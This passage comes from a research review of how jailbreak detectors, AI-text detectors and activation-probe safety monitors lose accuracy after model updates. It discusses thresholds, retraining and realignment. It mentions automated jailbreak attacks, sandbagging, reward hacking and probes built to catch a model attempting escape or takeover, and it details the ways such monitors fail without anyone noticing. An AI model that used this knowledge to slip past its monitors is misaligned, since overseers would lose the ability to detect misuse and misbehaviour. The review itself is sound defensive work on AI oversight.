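| Own labels, 1% false positives | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
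| Own labels, 0.3% false positives | 4.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Human labels, 1% false positives | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Human labels, 0.3% false positives | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, retraining the detector on its own labels left it slightly worse than not retraining it. At 0.3%, weekly retraining helped, but retraining every two months did not. The self-trained detector couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so a gap of half a point could be due to chance, but the gap between self-training and training on human labels is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

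After a full month of human labels, the retraining interval mattered much less. Detectors retrained monthly then did as well as those retrained weekly in the last month of data, missing 0.3% of jailbreaks at false-positive rates of both 1% and 0.1%. Long intervals seem to hurt detection mainly when the detector starts out weak.

The researchers also tried to save money by retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. Its miss rate was then 2.2% at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% when they used all the prompts and 2.0% with no retraining. The smaller set probably did worse because the detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is unsure about.

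Another way to save computation was to freeze the language model and retrain only a small classifying layer on top. At the same false-positive rate of 1%, retraining on human labels cut this version's misses from 3.6% to 0.1%, but retraining on its own labels raised them to 4.4%. The layer could clearly learn the new attacks, so the problem was the labels. Retraining all the weights of TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, cut its misses from 6.5% to 5.4% with its own labels and to 0.3% with human labels.

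Self-labelling should fail worst on an attack unlike anything in the training data. Piet and colleagues tested two such attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, which use a program to search for text that breaks a model's refusals. The self-trained detector flagged 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts (the paper gives no false-positive rate for this test). They didn't retrain the detector on these attacks. If they had, it would have labelled about nine in ten of the prompts harmless, leaving it in the same position as the detector that flagged five out of 50.

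A second check, built for such cases, ignores the wording of an attack. If a reply looks harmful, the system replaces the harmful request in the user's prompt with each of ten others in turn and sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral 7B. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the original prompt counts as a jailbreak. This check caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts at a false-positive rate of about 1%. Its accuracy on the dated jailbreaks did not decline over the ten months, but it caught only 81.5% of them, far fewer than the retrained detector. It would also miss an attack that works on B but not on Mistral.

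Prompts can change even without attackers. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on hate speech from 2017 to 2022 and found that, over those years, most got worse at recognising hateful text and better at recognising harmless text. One suggested cause is that models rely on a word's older meaning because their training data contains more examples of it. For example, "gammon" is a kind of ham, but in Britain it has also become an insult. A newer model may not fix this, since the older meaning may still be far more common in its training data.

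### Detectors of AI-written text

Among classifiers of model outputs, detectors that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text provide the best measurements of how quickly data goes stale. Researchers already know who wrote each text, so they don't have to label it by hand, and they can test detectors again whenever a new model is released.

Hao (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*. Hao had a series of OpenAI models answer two essay questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, 200 times each, and trained a separate detector on each model's essays. Each detector uses a set of decision trees to classify an essay by how predictable its sentences are to GPT-2, an old language model, rather than by the words directly.

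Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini worked well on essays from the others in that group, with an AUC above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Detectors trained on either of those two worked on the other but did poorly on the older models.

The time between model releases doesn't explain where this break falls. A detector trained on essays from GPT-4, which came out in 2023, still worked on o3-mini's essays. The break came at o4-mini, which OpenAI released less than three months after o3-mini. A single detector trained on essays from all the models recognised each model's essays very well, including those from o4-mini and GPT-5. The failure was therefore staleness in the strict sense, because fresh examples removed it. The experiment was small, with 100 test essays per model and only two questions.

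Model updates that keep the same product name may matter less. *M4* (2023) trained a detector on ChatGPT answers from March 2023 and found that it still worked on answers from September.

A detector can also lose accuracy when it has no training examples to go stale. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used method, scores a text x as

(log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where p is the probability under a fixed scoring model, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability for alternative wordings drawn from that model. Text by a language model tends to score high because it keeps to likely words. But this works only if the scoring model and the writer find the same words likely, and a new release can break that match. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoBench*, tested 14 detectors on 29 versions of seven model families. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.91 on Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and 0.65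 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from that October.

That is close to a worst case. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WaveDetect*, ran several detectors on part of the same collection and recorded the largest change in AUC between versions of each model:

| Detector | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 | 0.038 | 0.151 | 0.031 | 0.545 |
| RADAR | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.031 |
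| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| Binoculars | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.080 |

Most of the changes are below 0.1, and no family is the hardest for every detector. A developer could not have used one detector's record to predict another's.

Liu and colleagues found that training their detector on more data from old models could make it worse at detecting text from newer ones. They trained one version on plain text from 11 older models and another on a larger set, which added text sampled in other ways from the same models and text altered to evade detection. On held-out text from those 11 models, including altered text, the larger set raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.98. On versions of GPT-4o that neither detector was trained on, it lowered the average AUC from 0.85 to 0.81, and the AUC also fell for the other three newer model families. The extra data seems to have fitted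 the detector more closely to the old models.

AUC is a poor guide to how a detector will perform at the threshold a developer uses. On the older models, RADAR and Binoculars had nearly the same AUC, 0.83 and 0.84, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, RADAR caught 0.9% of the machine-written texts and Binoculars caught 35.8%. A fall of 0.05 in AUC could therefore make little difference or a large one at that threshold, and the AI-text figures are not directly comparable with those for jailbreaks.

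### Newer text or older detectors

If a detector does worse on a new model's text, the text may simply be harder to recognise, for new and old detectors alike. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, offer a way to check. They took 15 language models from three generations and had each one write 1,000 texts in plain prose, without headings or lists. Each model then judged all of the texts, along with 1,000 by people. These are the average error rates:

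| Detectors from | Misses on text from 2023 to early 2024 | Misses on text from 2024–25 | Misses on text from 2026 | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

The 2024–25 detectors missed 8.5 percentage points more of the 2026 text than of the text from their own generation. Most of this gap may come from the 2026 text being harder to detect, rather than from the detectors going out of date, because the 2026 detectors also missed 7.3 points more of the 2026 text than of the 2024–25 text. The comparison is rough because the two groups of detectors start from very different error rates.

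These detectors were general models following an instruction, not classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the study can't show how fast such examples lose their value. It does show that replacing the detector can matter far more than the age of the text. On 2026 text, moving from a 2024–25 model to a 2026 one cut misses from 48.1% to 13.4% and also cut false alarms. Performance varied widely even among the 2026 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.2% accuracy across all 15 writers.

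In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) found that detectors did no worse on text from newer models. They collected English and Russian texts from 38 language models and trained detectors on them, including two that mark which passages of a mixed text a model wrote. They measured these two by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the AI-written passages and raises few false alarms. One detector's F1 rose by 0.11 for each year later that the writing model came out. The other's rose by 0.045, which could be chance.

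They advise against reading the upward slope as a benefit of newness, because it reflects what the training data covered. The oldest models in the test were small open ones, such as the first Llama, and were rare in the training data. The newest were mostly well-known commercial models, which were common in it. In another test, the same detectors transferred less well to text from GPT-2, which is older than almost anything they had trained on. A detector can fail on text from old models as well as new ones if its training data has no examples of that text.

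This also removes the apparent conflict with Hao's result. The training data in *LLMTrace* included text from the newer models, and the training data for Hao's combined detector included text from GPT-5, so neither result shows that a detector trained today will work on next year's models.

Tolstykh and colleagues came closer to testing that by leaving the Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama families out of training, one at a time. F1 on the missing family's text never fell by more than about 0.01. A detector trained on a broad enough collection evidently learns something that many models share. But the models left in training came from the same period as the ones left out, and the DeepSeek model was built on one from Alibaba's Qwen family, which stayed in training. A new release may differ from all of its predecessors, and this test doesn't measure how well a detector would handle that.

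Other results suggest that broader training data has limits. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that pooling several training datasets did not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar topics and writers. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained detectors on every combination of seven models, six prompt styles and four subject areas. The detectors were almost perfect under their training conditions and much worse elsewhere, sometimes when only the prompt style had changed. In some cases the drop in performance correlated with shifts in features such as verb tense or pronoun use, but no single feature explained every drop.

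The prompt result matters even for a developer that never changes its model, because rewriting the assistant's system prompt might be enough to make it produce text that is unfamiliar to an output classifier.

### Classifiers of harm, reward hacking and hallucination

The developer wants to catch misbehaviour in B's replies, but there is very little direct evidence on how well older data serves that purpose. No published study seems to have trained a classifier on one model's harmful replies, reward hacking or hallucinations and then compared its performance on a later release with that of a classifier trained on fresh examples.

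*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) used classifiers from 2019 and 2020 to look for gender bias in the outputs of 15 GPT models. The classifiers were trained on text that predates GPT-4, and the paper lists as a limitation that they may systematically miss harm in the later models' outputs. If so, those models would look less biased than they are. The paper doesn't measure this effect.

In the study closest to a direct test, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a question. They split nine open models into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one. On hard mathematics problems, the weak models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. They trained one set of judges on the weak models' answers and another on the strong models', using three base models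 and three training methods.

They then compared the judges in two ways. With Acc(J, R) for the accuracy of judge J on answers R, the first measure is

Acc(J_weak, strong) − Acc(J_weak, weak),

the change when an old judge moves from old answers to new ones. On the mathematics problems it was negative for every base model and training method. This alone doesn't show staleness, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. The second measure,

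Acc(J_strong, strong) − Acc(J_weak, strong),

is staleness as defined earlier, with accuracy as the result. Fresh training data consistently helped, most of all with DPO. In the other direction the problem was smaller, and judges trained on strong models' answers lost little or nothing on the weak models' answers compared with judges trained on those.

These experiments help show how far the AI-text results can stand in for the missing results on harm classifiers. The obvious objection is that an AI-text detector has only style to go on, so any change of style can defeat it. In the developer's 1,000 labelled conversations, A wrote both the harmful and the harmless replies, so its general style can't separate them and a classifier has some reason to learn what they contain. If this objection is right, the AI-text results are too pessimistic about harm classifiers.

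This is partly right, but Singh and colleagues' judges had the same protection, because both answers in every pair came from the same model. They still did worse than freshly trained judges when the models changed. A harm classifier could pick up similar shortcuts. If A's harmful replies usually open with cheerful agreement and its refusals with an apology, the classifier may learn to recognize the openings. B might give the same dangerous instructions after a paragraph of warnings, and the classifier could mistake that for a refusal.

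Detecting hallucinations is closest to what Singh and colleagues tested, since it also depends on whether an answer is right. Their result gives reason to expect a hallucination classifier to lose accuracy when it is used on a stronger model, although picking the better of two answers is easier than judging one alone.

For reward hacking, the AI-text results may be too optimistic, because a new model can use a trick that its predecessor never used. For instance, a classifier trained on replies from before GPT-5.1 would have had no examples of calculator hacking, and might have missed it even if it could detect every older trick.

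Self-labelling is a risky way to adapt a classifier from A's replies to B's. It worked on jailbreaks because each week's prompts resembled the previous week's. A release is more like the sudden arrival of GCG, at least when the two models differ as sharply as o3-mini and o4-mini. Giving B to 1% of users first doesn't make the change more gradual for the classifier, because every reply those users get comes from B. But it would give the developer some of B's replies for people to label before the full release.

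## Probes that read a model's internal activations

When the developer replaces model A with model B, it can keep the probe trained on A's activations and run it on B's. This works only if B represents harm in much the same way as A did. Alternatively, the developer can run the 1,000 labelled conversations through B and train a new probe on the resulting activations. The new probe doesn't need B to represent harm as A did, but A wrote the replies in those conversations, so the probe learns from B's activations on text that B would not have written.

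Unfamiliar text and changes to the model can each make a probe fail, even when the other is absent.

### Training on text the model did not write

Stale data is mostly not a problem for probes that read only the user's message, because the user writes the message whichever model answers it. It is a problem for probes that read replies, because the activations a model computes for text it didn't write may differ from those it computes while writing similar text itself.

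*Testing few-shot coup probes* discusses a probe meant to catch a model trying to escape or take over. Natural examples are scarce, so the researchers consider forcing the model to output something malicious and saving the activations. They don't expect this to work very well, since the activations are probably different when the model acts maliciously without being forced. They suggest adding the activations from any real attempts the probe catches to the saved ones.

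If B would refuse nearly all the harmful requests in A's conversations, A's harmful replies are very improbable text for B, while A's harmless replies are only slightly unusual. A probe trained on B's activations might therefore learn to detect improbable text rather than harmful content. It would separate the labelled examples well but miss a harmful reply that B wrote itself, because a model's own replies are seldom improbable to it.

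Rewriting the replies can also raise or lower a probe's apparent accuracy. *A Deception Probe Result Changed When I Averaged Different* compared Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's original sandbagging responses, in which the model deliberately performs below its ability, with versions placed in a fixed answer template. The template raised the AUC by 0.207 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response, but lowered it by 0.192 for a separately trained probe that averaged only the last four tokens. The author later corrected how the training responses were built, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, a developer that tests a probe on artificial replies could easily misjudge how well it works on real ones.

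Artificial examples can usefully supplement real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes for spam and dishonesty trained on very few positive examples. Adding examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. With only one to ten real positives, training on many negatives also worked better on average than training on a balanced set. So if the developer finds only five real cases of misbehaviour by B, it should still use them, but it shouldn't add thousands of artificial ones.

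A probe's performance can depend more on the subject matter of the examples than on who wrote them. *Cross-Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* trained a deception probe on each of three datasets for each of five models, then tested it on the other two datasets with the same model and layer. The mean AUC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Only 11 of the 30 cross-dataset results were below 0.5, so those 11 must have averaged 0.41 or less. In those cases, the probe tended to score honest text as more deceptive than deceptive text.

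*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes two earlier studies that got different results when they tested probes on new kinds of data. Cheng Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word-count classifiers performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data. Leon Bergen and colleagues trained reward-hacking probes on synthetic examples, and these did transfer to test environments outside their training data. Probes trained on synthetic data can therefore generalize, but a good score on data similar to the training data is weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept.

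### Long inputs and Google's Gemini probes

Google DeepMind trained its probes for Gemini on short texts, but real users send long ones. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), the standard probe, which averages over all the tokens, missed 99% of harmful long inputs.

Averaging scores across tokens explains much of this. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores 0. The average is 5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.05 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch.

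Letting the probe learn which tokens to weight more heavily hardly helped, and it still missed 88%. The best design computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a harmful passage. It missed 3%, even though its training data contained no long texts. Training on long texts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The researchers consider jailbreaks and conversations with many turns only partly solved.

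Using the highest window score probably causes more false alarms on long harmless texts, because they have more windows that could score high by accident. A developer would have to check for those false alarms as well. Length could also be a problem in a change from A to B if B accepts much longer inputs. The 1,000 labelled conversations would then contain nothing like the documents people start to paste in, and retraining the probe on B's activations for those conversations wouldn't fix that.

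### Frozen probes after an update

Three papers from 2026 tested what happens to a probe when the model's weights change and the probe doesn't. Their headline results look incompatible.

Duan trained probes on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran them on updated copies. The probes looked for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts in XSTest, a test set that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones using the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Duan trained each probe at six layers, on five random subsamples of the data. A big drop means a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC:

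| Update | Results | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, two other weight-only methods | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuned adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
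| Adapter trained on a quantised model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The table contains far fewer independent tests than results. The 240 results in the last row all come from one training recipe on two models, and the merged adapters are the same ones as in the row above. But the difference between the effects of quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. Retraining the safety adapter with different random seeds moved the median change by at most 0.024.

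Tsatsos started from four base models, which have had no training as assistants, and applied each probe to two successors. One was the developer's own chat version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base model on about 800,000 texts, mostly written by a stronger model. Both successors had been changed much more than a small adapter would change a model, yet AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

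Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also found AUC almost unchanged, but they froze both the probe and its threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of benign prompts. After one update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by 0.006. At a million benign prompts a day, that would mean about 141,000 more false alarms a day.

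### How a direction can rotate without hurting the ranking

Tsatsos also found that the safety direction, which points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in activation space, rotated by 17° to 35°. This rotation might cause a probe built around the old direction to fail.

A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, w the learned weights and b a constant. Only changes in x along w affect the score. The new model's safety direction can therefore rotate a long way into dimensions perpendicular to w, and the probe will still rank the prompts much as before.

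Even the loss from an unlucky rotation is modest. Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds, with centres d standard deviations apart along the safety direction. The AUC of a probe aligned with that direction is

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe at an angle θ to it retains a separation of d·cos θ. A new probe on the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to d = 2.09. The rotation was 35.1°, so the old probe should retain 82% of that separation and reach about 0.886. It actually reached 0.897. The other three distilled models also lost less separation than the angle predicted, though the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

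The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and these rotated by similar amounts under distillation.

The small changes in AUC hide some staleness, however, because they compare the old probe on two models and not an old probe with a new one on the same model. Tsatsos reports both:

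| Base model and successor | Rotation | Old probe, base model | Old probe, successor | New probe, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
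| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

A new probe was better in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. The old probe seemed to hold steady partly because safe and unsafe prompts were easier to separate in the successors. On OR-Bench, the advantage of a new probe ranged from −0.03 to 0.06. A developer might reasonably accept this small amount of staleness to avoid retraining.

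### How a stable AUC can hide a broken threshold

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if an update adds the same amount to every score. But more prompts will then score above the unchanged threshold.

Suppose benign prompts have normally distributed scores with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. The share that a threshold T flags is

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

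so a 1% rate requires T = 2.33. Let harmful prompts have the same spread and a mean of 2.5. These are the results after some small changes:

| | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 57% | 0.961 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.961 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 and the benign spread grows by a tenth | 4.8% | 75% | 0.954 |
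| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.24% | 37% | 0.961 |

A shift of half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms. The slightly wider spread adds another 1.4 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, more than the 1% the developer allowed in total, because the threshold is far out in the tail, where small changes in spread matter most. The wider spread lowers the AUC by less than 0.01. In the last row, the probe catches a third fewer harmful prompts, but the developer would probably notice nothing, or be pleased to see fewer false alarms.

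The false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use are the probe's operating point. Shire and Kim measured it for 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 comparisons. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. These are some of them:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
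|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
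| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, chat | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

(The multipliers average many random splits of the data, so the first is a little higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.)

The last row is the most worrying for safety because the probe lost half of its detections while its AUC barely changed. It is the only such case among the 18, so it can't show how common the problem is. Where the rate rose, ordinary users would have more of their harmless prompts flagged. At one middle layer of Mistral-7B, the probe flagged 5% of XSTest's harmless prompts before the update from base to chat model and 48% after it.

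Updates that began with a base model moved the threshold more often than updates between chat models, but Shire and Kim warn against concluding that the kind of update is the cause. They used raw prompts for the first group and chat-formatted prompts for most of the second, and they also changed the dataset.

To test the simple account in the example, they shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then compared the resulting false-positive rate with the real one. The predicted rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate in 90.5% of 63 comparisons at various layers, against 73% when they only shifted the scores. Most of those comparisons were easy because the real rate had hardly changed. In the 22 where it had, shifting and stretching came within that factor in 17 and shifting alone in nine, so the spread matters in practice too.

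The data used for fine-tuning affected the threshold more than the length of training did. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions and on safety data. The error in the false-positive rate, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers, was five to seven times as large for the safety data. The error was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400. Each adapter came from a single run, but the result suggests that the number of updates is a poor measure of how stale a probe is. The result is also inconvenient because developers are likely to add safety training when they are most concerned about misuse.

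### How far the results agree

The three papers differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models, 2B and 7B | Four base models, 7B to 32B | Base and chat models, up to 9B |
| Main updates | Quantisation and small adapters | Distillation and chat training | Public releases and post-training steps |
| Probe targets | Harm, personal information, high stakes, XSTest | XSTest and OR-Bench | Harmful prompts from two datasets |
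| Layers | Six fixed layers | Chosen for accuracy on the old model | Chosen for accuracy on the old model |
| Tokens read | The last one | Average of the last eight | Average over the prompt |
| Main measure | AUC | AUC | False-positive rate at a frozen threshold |

Tsatsos's results don't really conflict with Shire and Kim's, since both found stable rankings. Tsatsos counted what the probes flagged at their default setting, not at a threshold set for a target false-positive rate. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%, which suggests that the scores shifted in Tsatsos's study too. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous paper on two other model families, in which rankings stayed stable but a threshold set for 5% false positives drifted.

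Duan's quantisation results agree with the others on AUC, but Duan did not report the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold. The results therefore do not rule out that a probe keeps its AUC on a quantised model but flags the wrong share of prompts.

The remaining disagreement, about AUC after fine-tuning, comes partly from what the probes look for. Big drops affected 57% of Duan's results for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for XSTest. Even if none of the XSTest drops came from quantisation, they would make up only about 12% of the fine-tuned results. So on XSTest, the one test set they share, Duan's and Tsatsos's results are much closer than their headline findings suggest. Probes for personal information may be especially fragile because they have to detect a narrow surface feature, and because some of Duan's adapters retrained that behaviour.

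The choice of test set can't be the whole explanation. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used XSTest with two Qwen2.5 chat models and fine-tuned them on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUC of ordinary probes fell by 0.048 to 0.098.

Like Duan, though, Bakker and Louizos used six fixed layers, several of which a developer would never have picked. When Shire and Kim compared public models at the layers they had chosen, no AUC changed by more than 0.006, while at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106. Even so, only two of 156 results across layers in their first group of updates would have counted as big drops, so layer choice doesn't fully explain the gap between their results and Duan's either. In their own fine-tunes, AUC fell by up to 0.047 even at the chosen layer, though the adapter with the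 largest fall had trained on some of the test prompts. Reading only the last token may also make a probe more fragile. When Shire and Kim tried that, AUC fell by up to 0.048 for one update, though they had also chosen the layers again. They describe the gap as unexplained.

In all three papers, the information that the probes read survives the update. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, and new probes in the other two papers did about as well as the originals or slightly better. An update seems to move the signal and seldom destroys it, which is why probes can be repaired with little effort.

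The developer's choice of test matters most. Checking AUC after an update would have caught many of the failures Duan found, but almost none of those Shire and Kim found. Across the 156 results from different layers, Duan's criteria flagged about 2% of the cases where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Running stored benign prompts through the new model and counting how many the probe flagged caught 94% of those cases and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. This count needs no new labels, but it can't show whether the probe still recognises harm. To check that, the developer also has to rescore its labelled harmful prompts.

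### Resetting the threshold

If only the threshold is wrong, the developer can run its stored benign prompts through the new model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts, and the false-positive rate returned to an average of 0.98 to 1.02 times its target.

A single threshold reset is less precise than those averages. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true false-positive rate is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

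Resetting the probe's threshold restores only the false-positive rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, the probe flagged 40% of harmful prompts before the update, 79% after it, and 35% after the reset. The apparent improvement came entirely from flagging more prompts of every kind. If an update has damaged the probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, a reset will return false positives to 1%, but the probe will catch very few harmful prompts.

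The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. A threshold set on short questions from A's first year may flag far more than 1% of the long documents that people now send to B. Setting the threshold on live traffic, so that the probe flags the same share as before, works while the share of harmful prompts stays constant but fails when misuse becomes more common. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, these prompts took up most of the fixed number the probe could flag, the threshold rose, and on one of the datasets the probe caught only about a fifth of them.

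Another repair recalculates the average and spread of each activation value, which the probe uses to put its inputs on a common scale. This worked fairly well on a set that was half harmful, like the training set, but on traffic that was 99% benign it raised false positives to between five and 24 times the target. The probe had learned to treat the midpoint between harmful and benign prompts as neutral, and the new averages moved ordinary benign prompts to that neutral point.

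### Realigning the activations

Duan's repair deals with the ranking. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and saves both sets of activations. It then fits a map M that turns each new activation into something close to the old one, and gives the result to the old probe:

score = w·(Mx) + b.

With a linear probe, realignment adds no work while the assistant is running, since w·(Mx) equals (Mᵀw)·x. The developer can compute Mᵀw once and use it as the probe's new weights. Realignment in effect retrains the probe without labels.

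Duan tried the repair on 216 results, of which 111 were stale enough to need it, and it succeeded in all 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70, but most of the probes' performance returned. Personal-information probes returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmful-request probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, the results were far worse than with no repair, so the gain came from matching the two models.

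Realigning a probe does not reliably fix its threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 comparisons, including some with models they had fine-tuned themselves. With an unrestricted linear map, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it missed by that much in 13. A map that reproduces the old activations well on average can still distort the probe's highest scores on benign inputs, which the threshold depends on. Developers should reset the threshold after realigning a probe.

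Realignment also requires the old model, or activations saved from it on prompts the developer still has. Duan's tests covered only fine-tunes and quantised copies, where each layer of the new model corresponds to one in the old, so they provide no evidence that realignment would work on a new release with a different architecture.

### Anchored probes

Activations from unrelated models mean different things even when they have the same number of dimensions. When Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes for trivia questions between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, the probes did no better than chance.

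Their alternative is to describe a text by how it relates to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. Each model processes the same 300 or 600 anchors. For any new text, the system joins the activations from all layers into one long vector g and computes its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor a:

angle = arccos( g·a / (|g| |a|) ).

The probe takes these angles as its input. With 300 anchors, the input is 300 numbers whatever the size of the model, and the 17th number always refers to the 17th anchor. If two models place the same texts close together, a probe trained on one can work on the other. Applying the probe to a new model requires only one pass over the anchors, with no labels.

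In the safety test, the probe had to predict whether another language model would label a reply unsafe. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos picked the source probe that had worked best on other models for which they had labels. The figures are AUC on replies to prompts from two public datasets:

| | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
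| Anchored probe, trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Anchored probe carried over, average of six models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Carried over to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Carried over to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Carried over to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

The last three models come from families that were not used to choose the probes. Some of those figures are very noisy because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' replies to BeaverTails prompts were unsafe. A test set of 200 replies would contain between two and ten unsafe ones.

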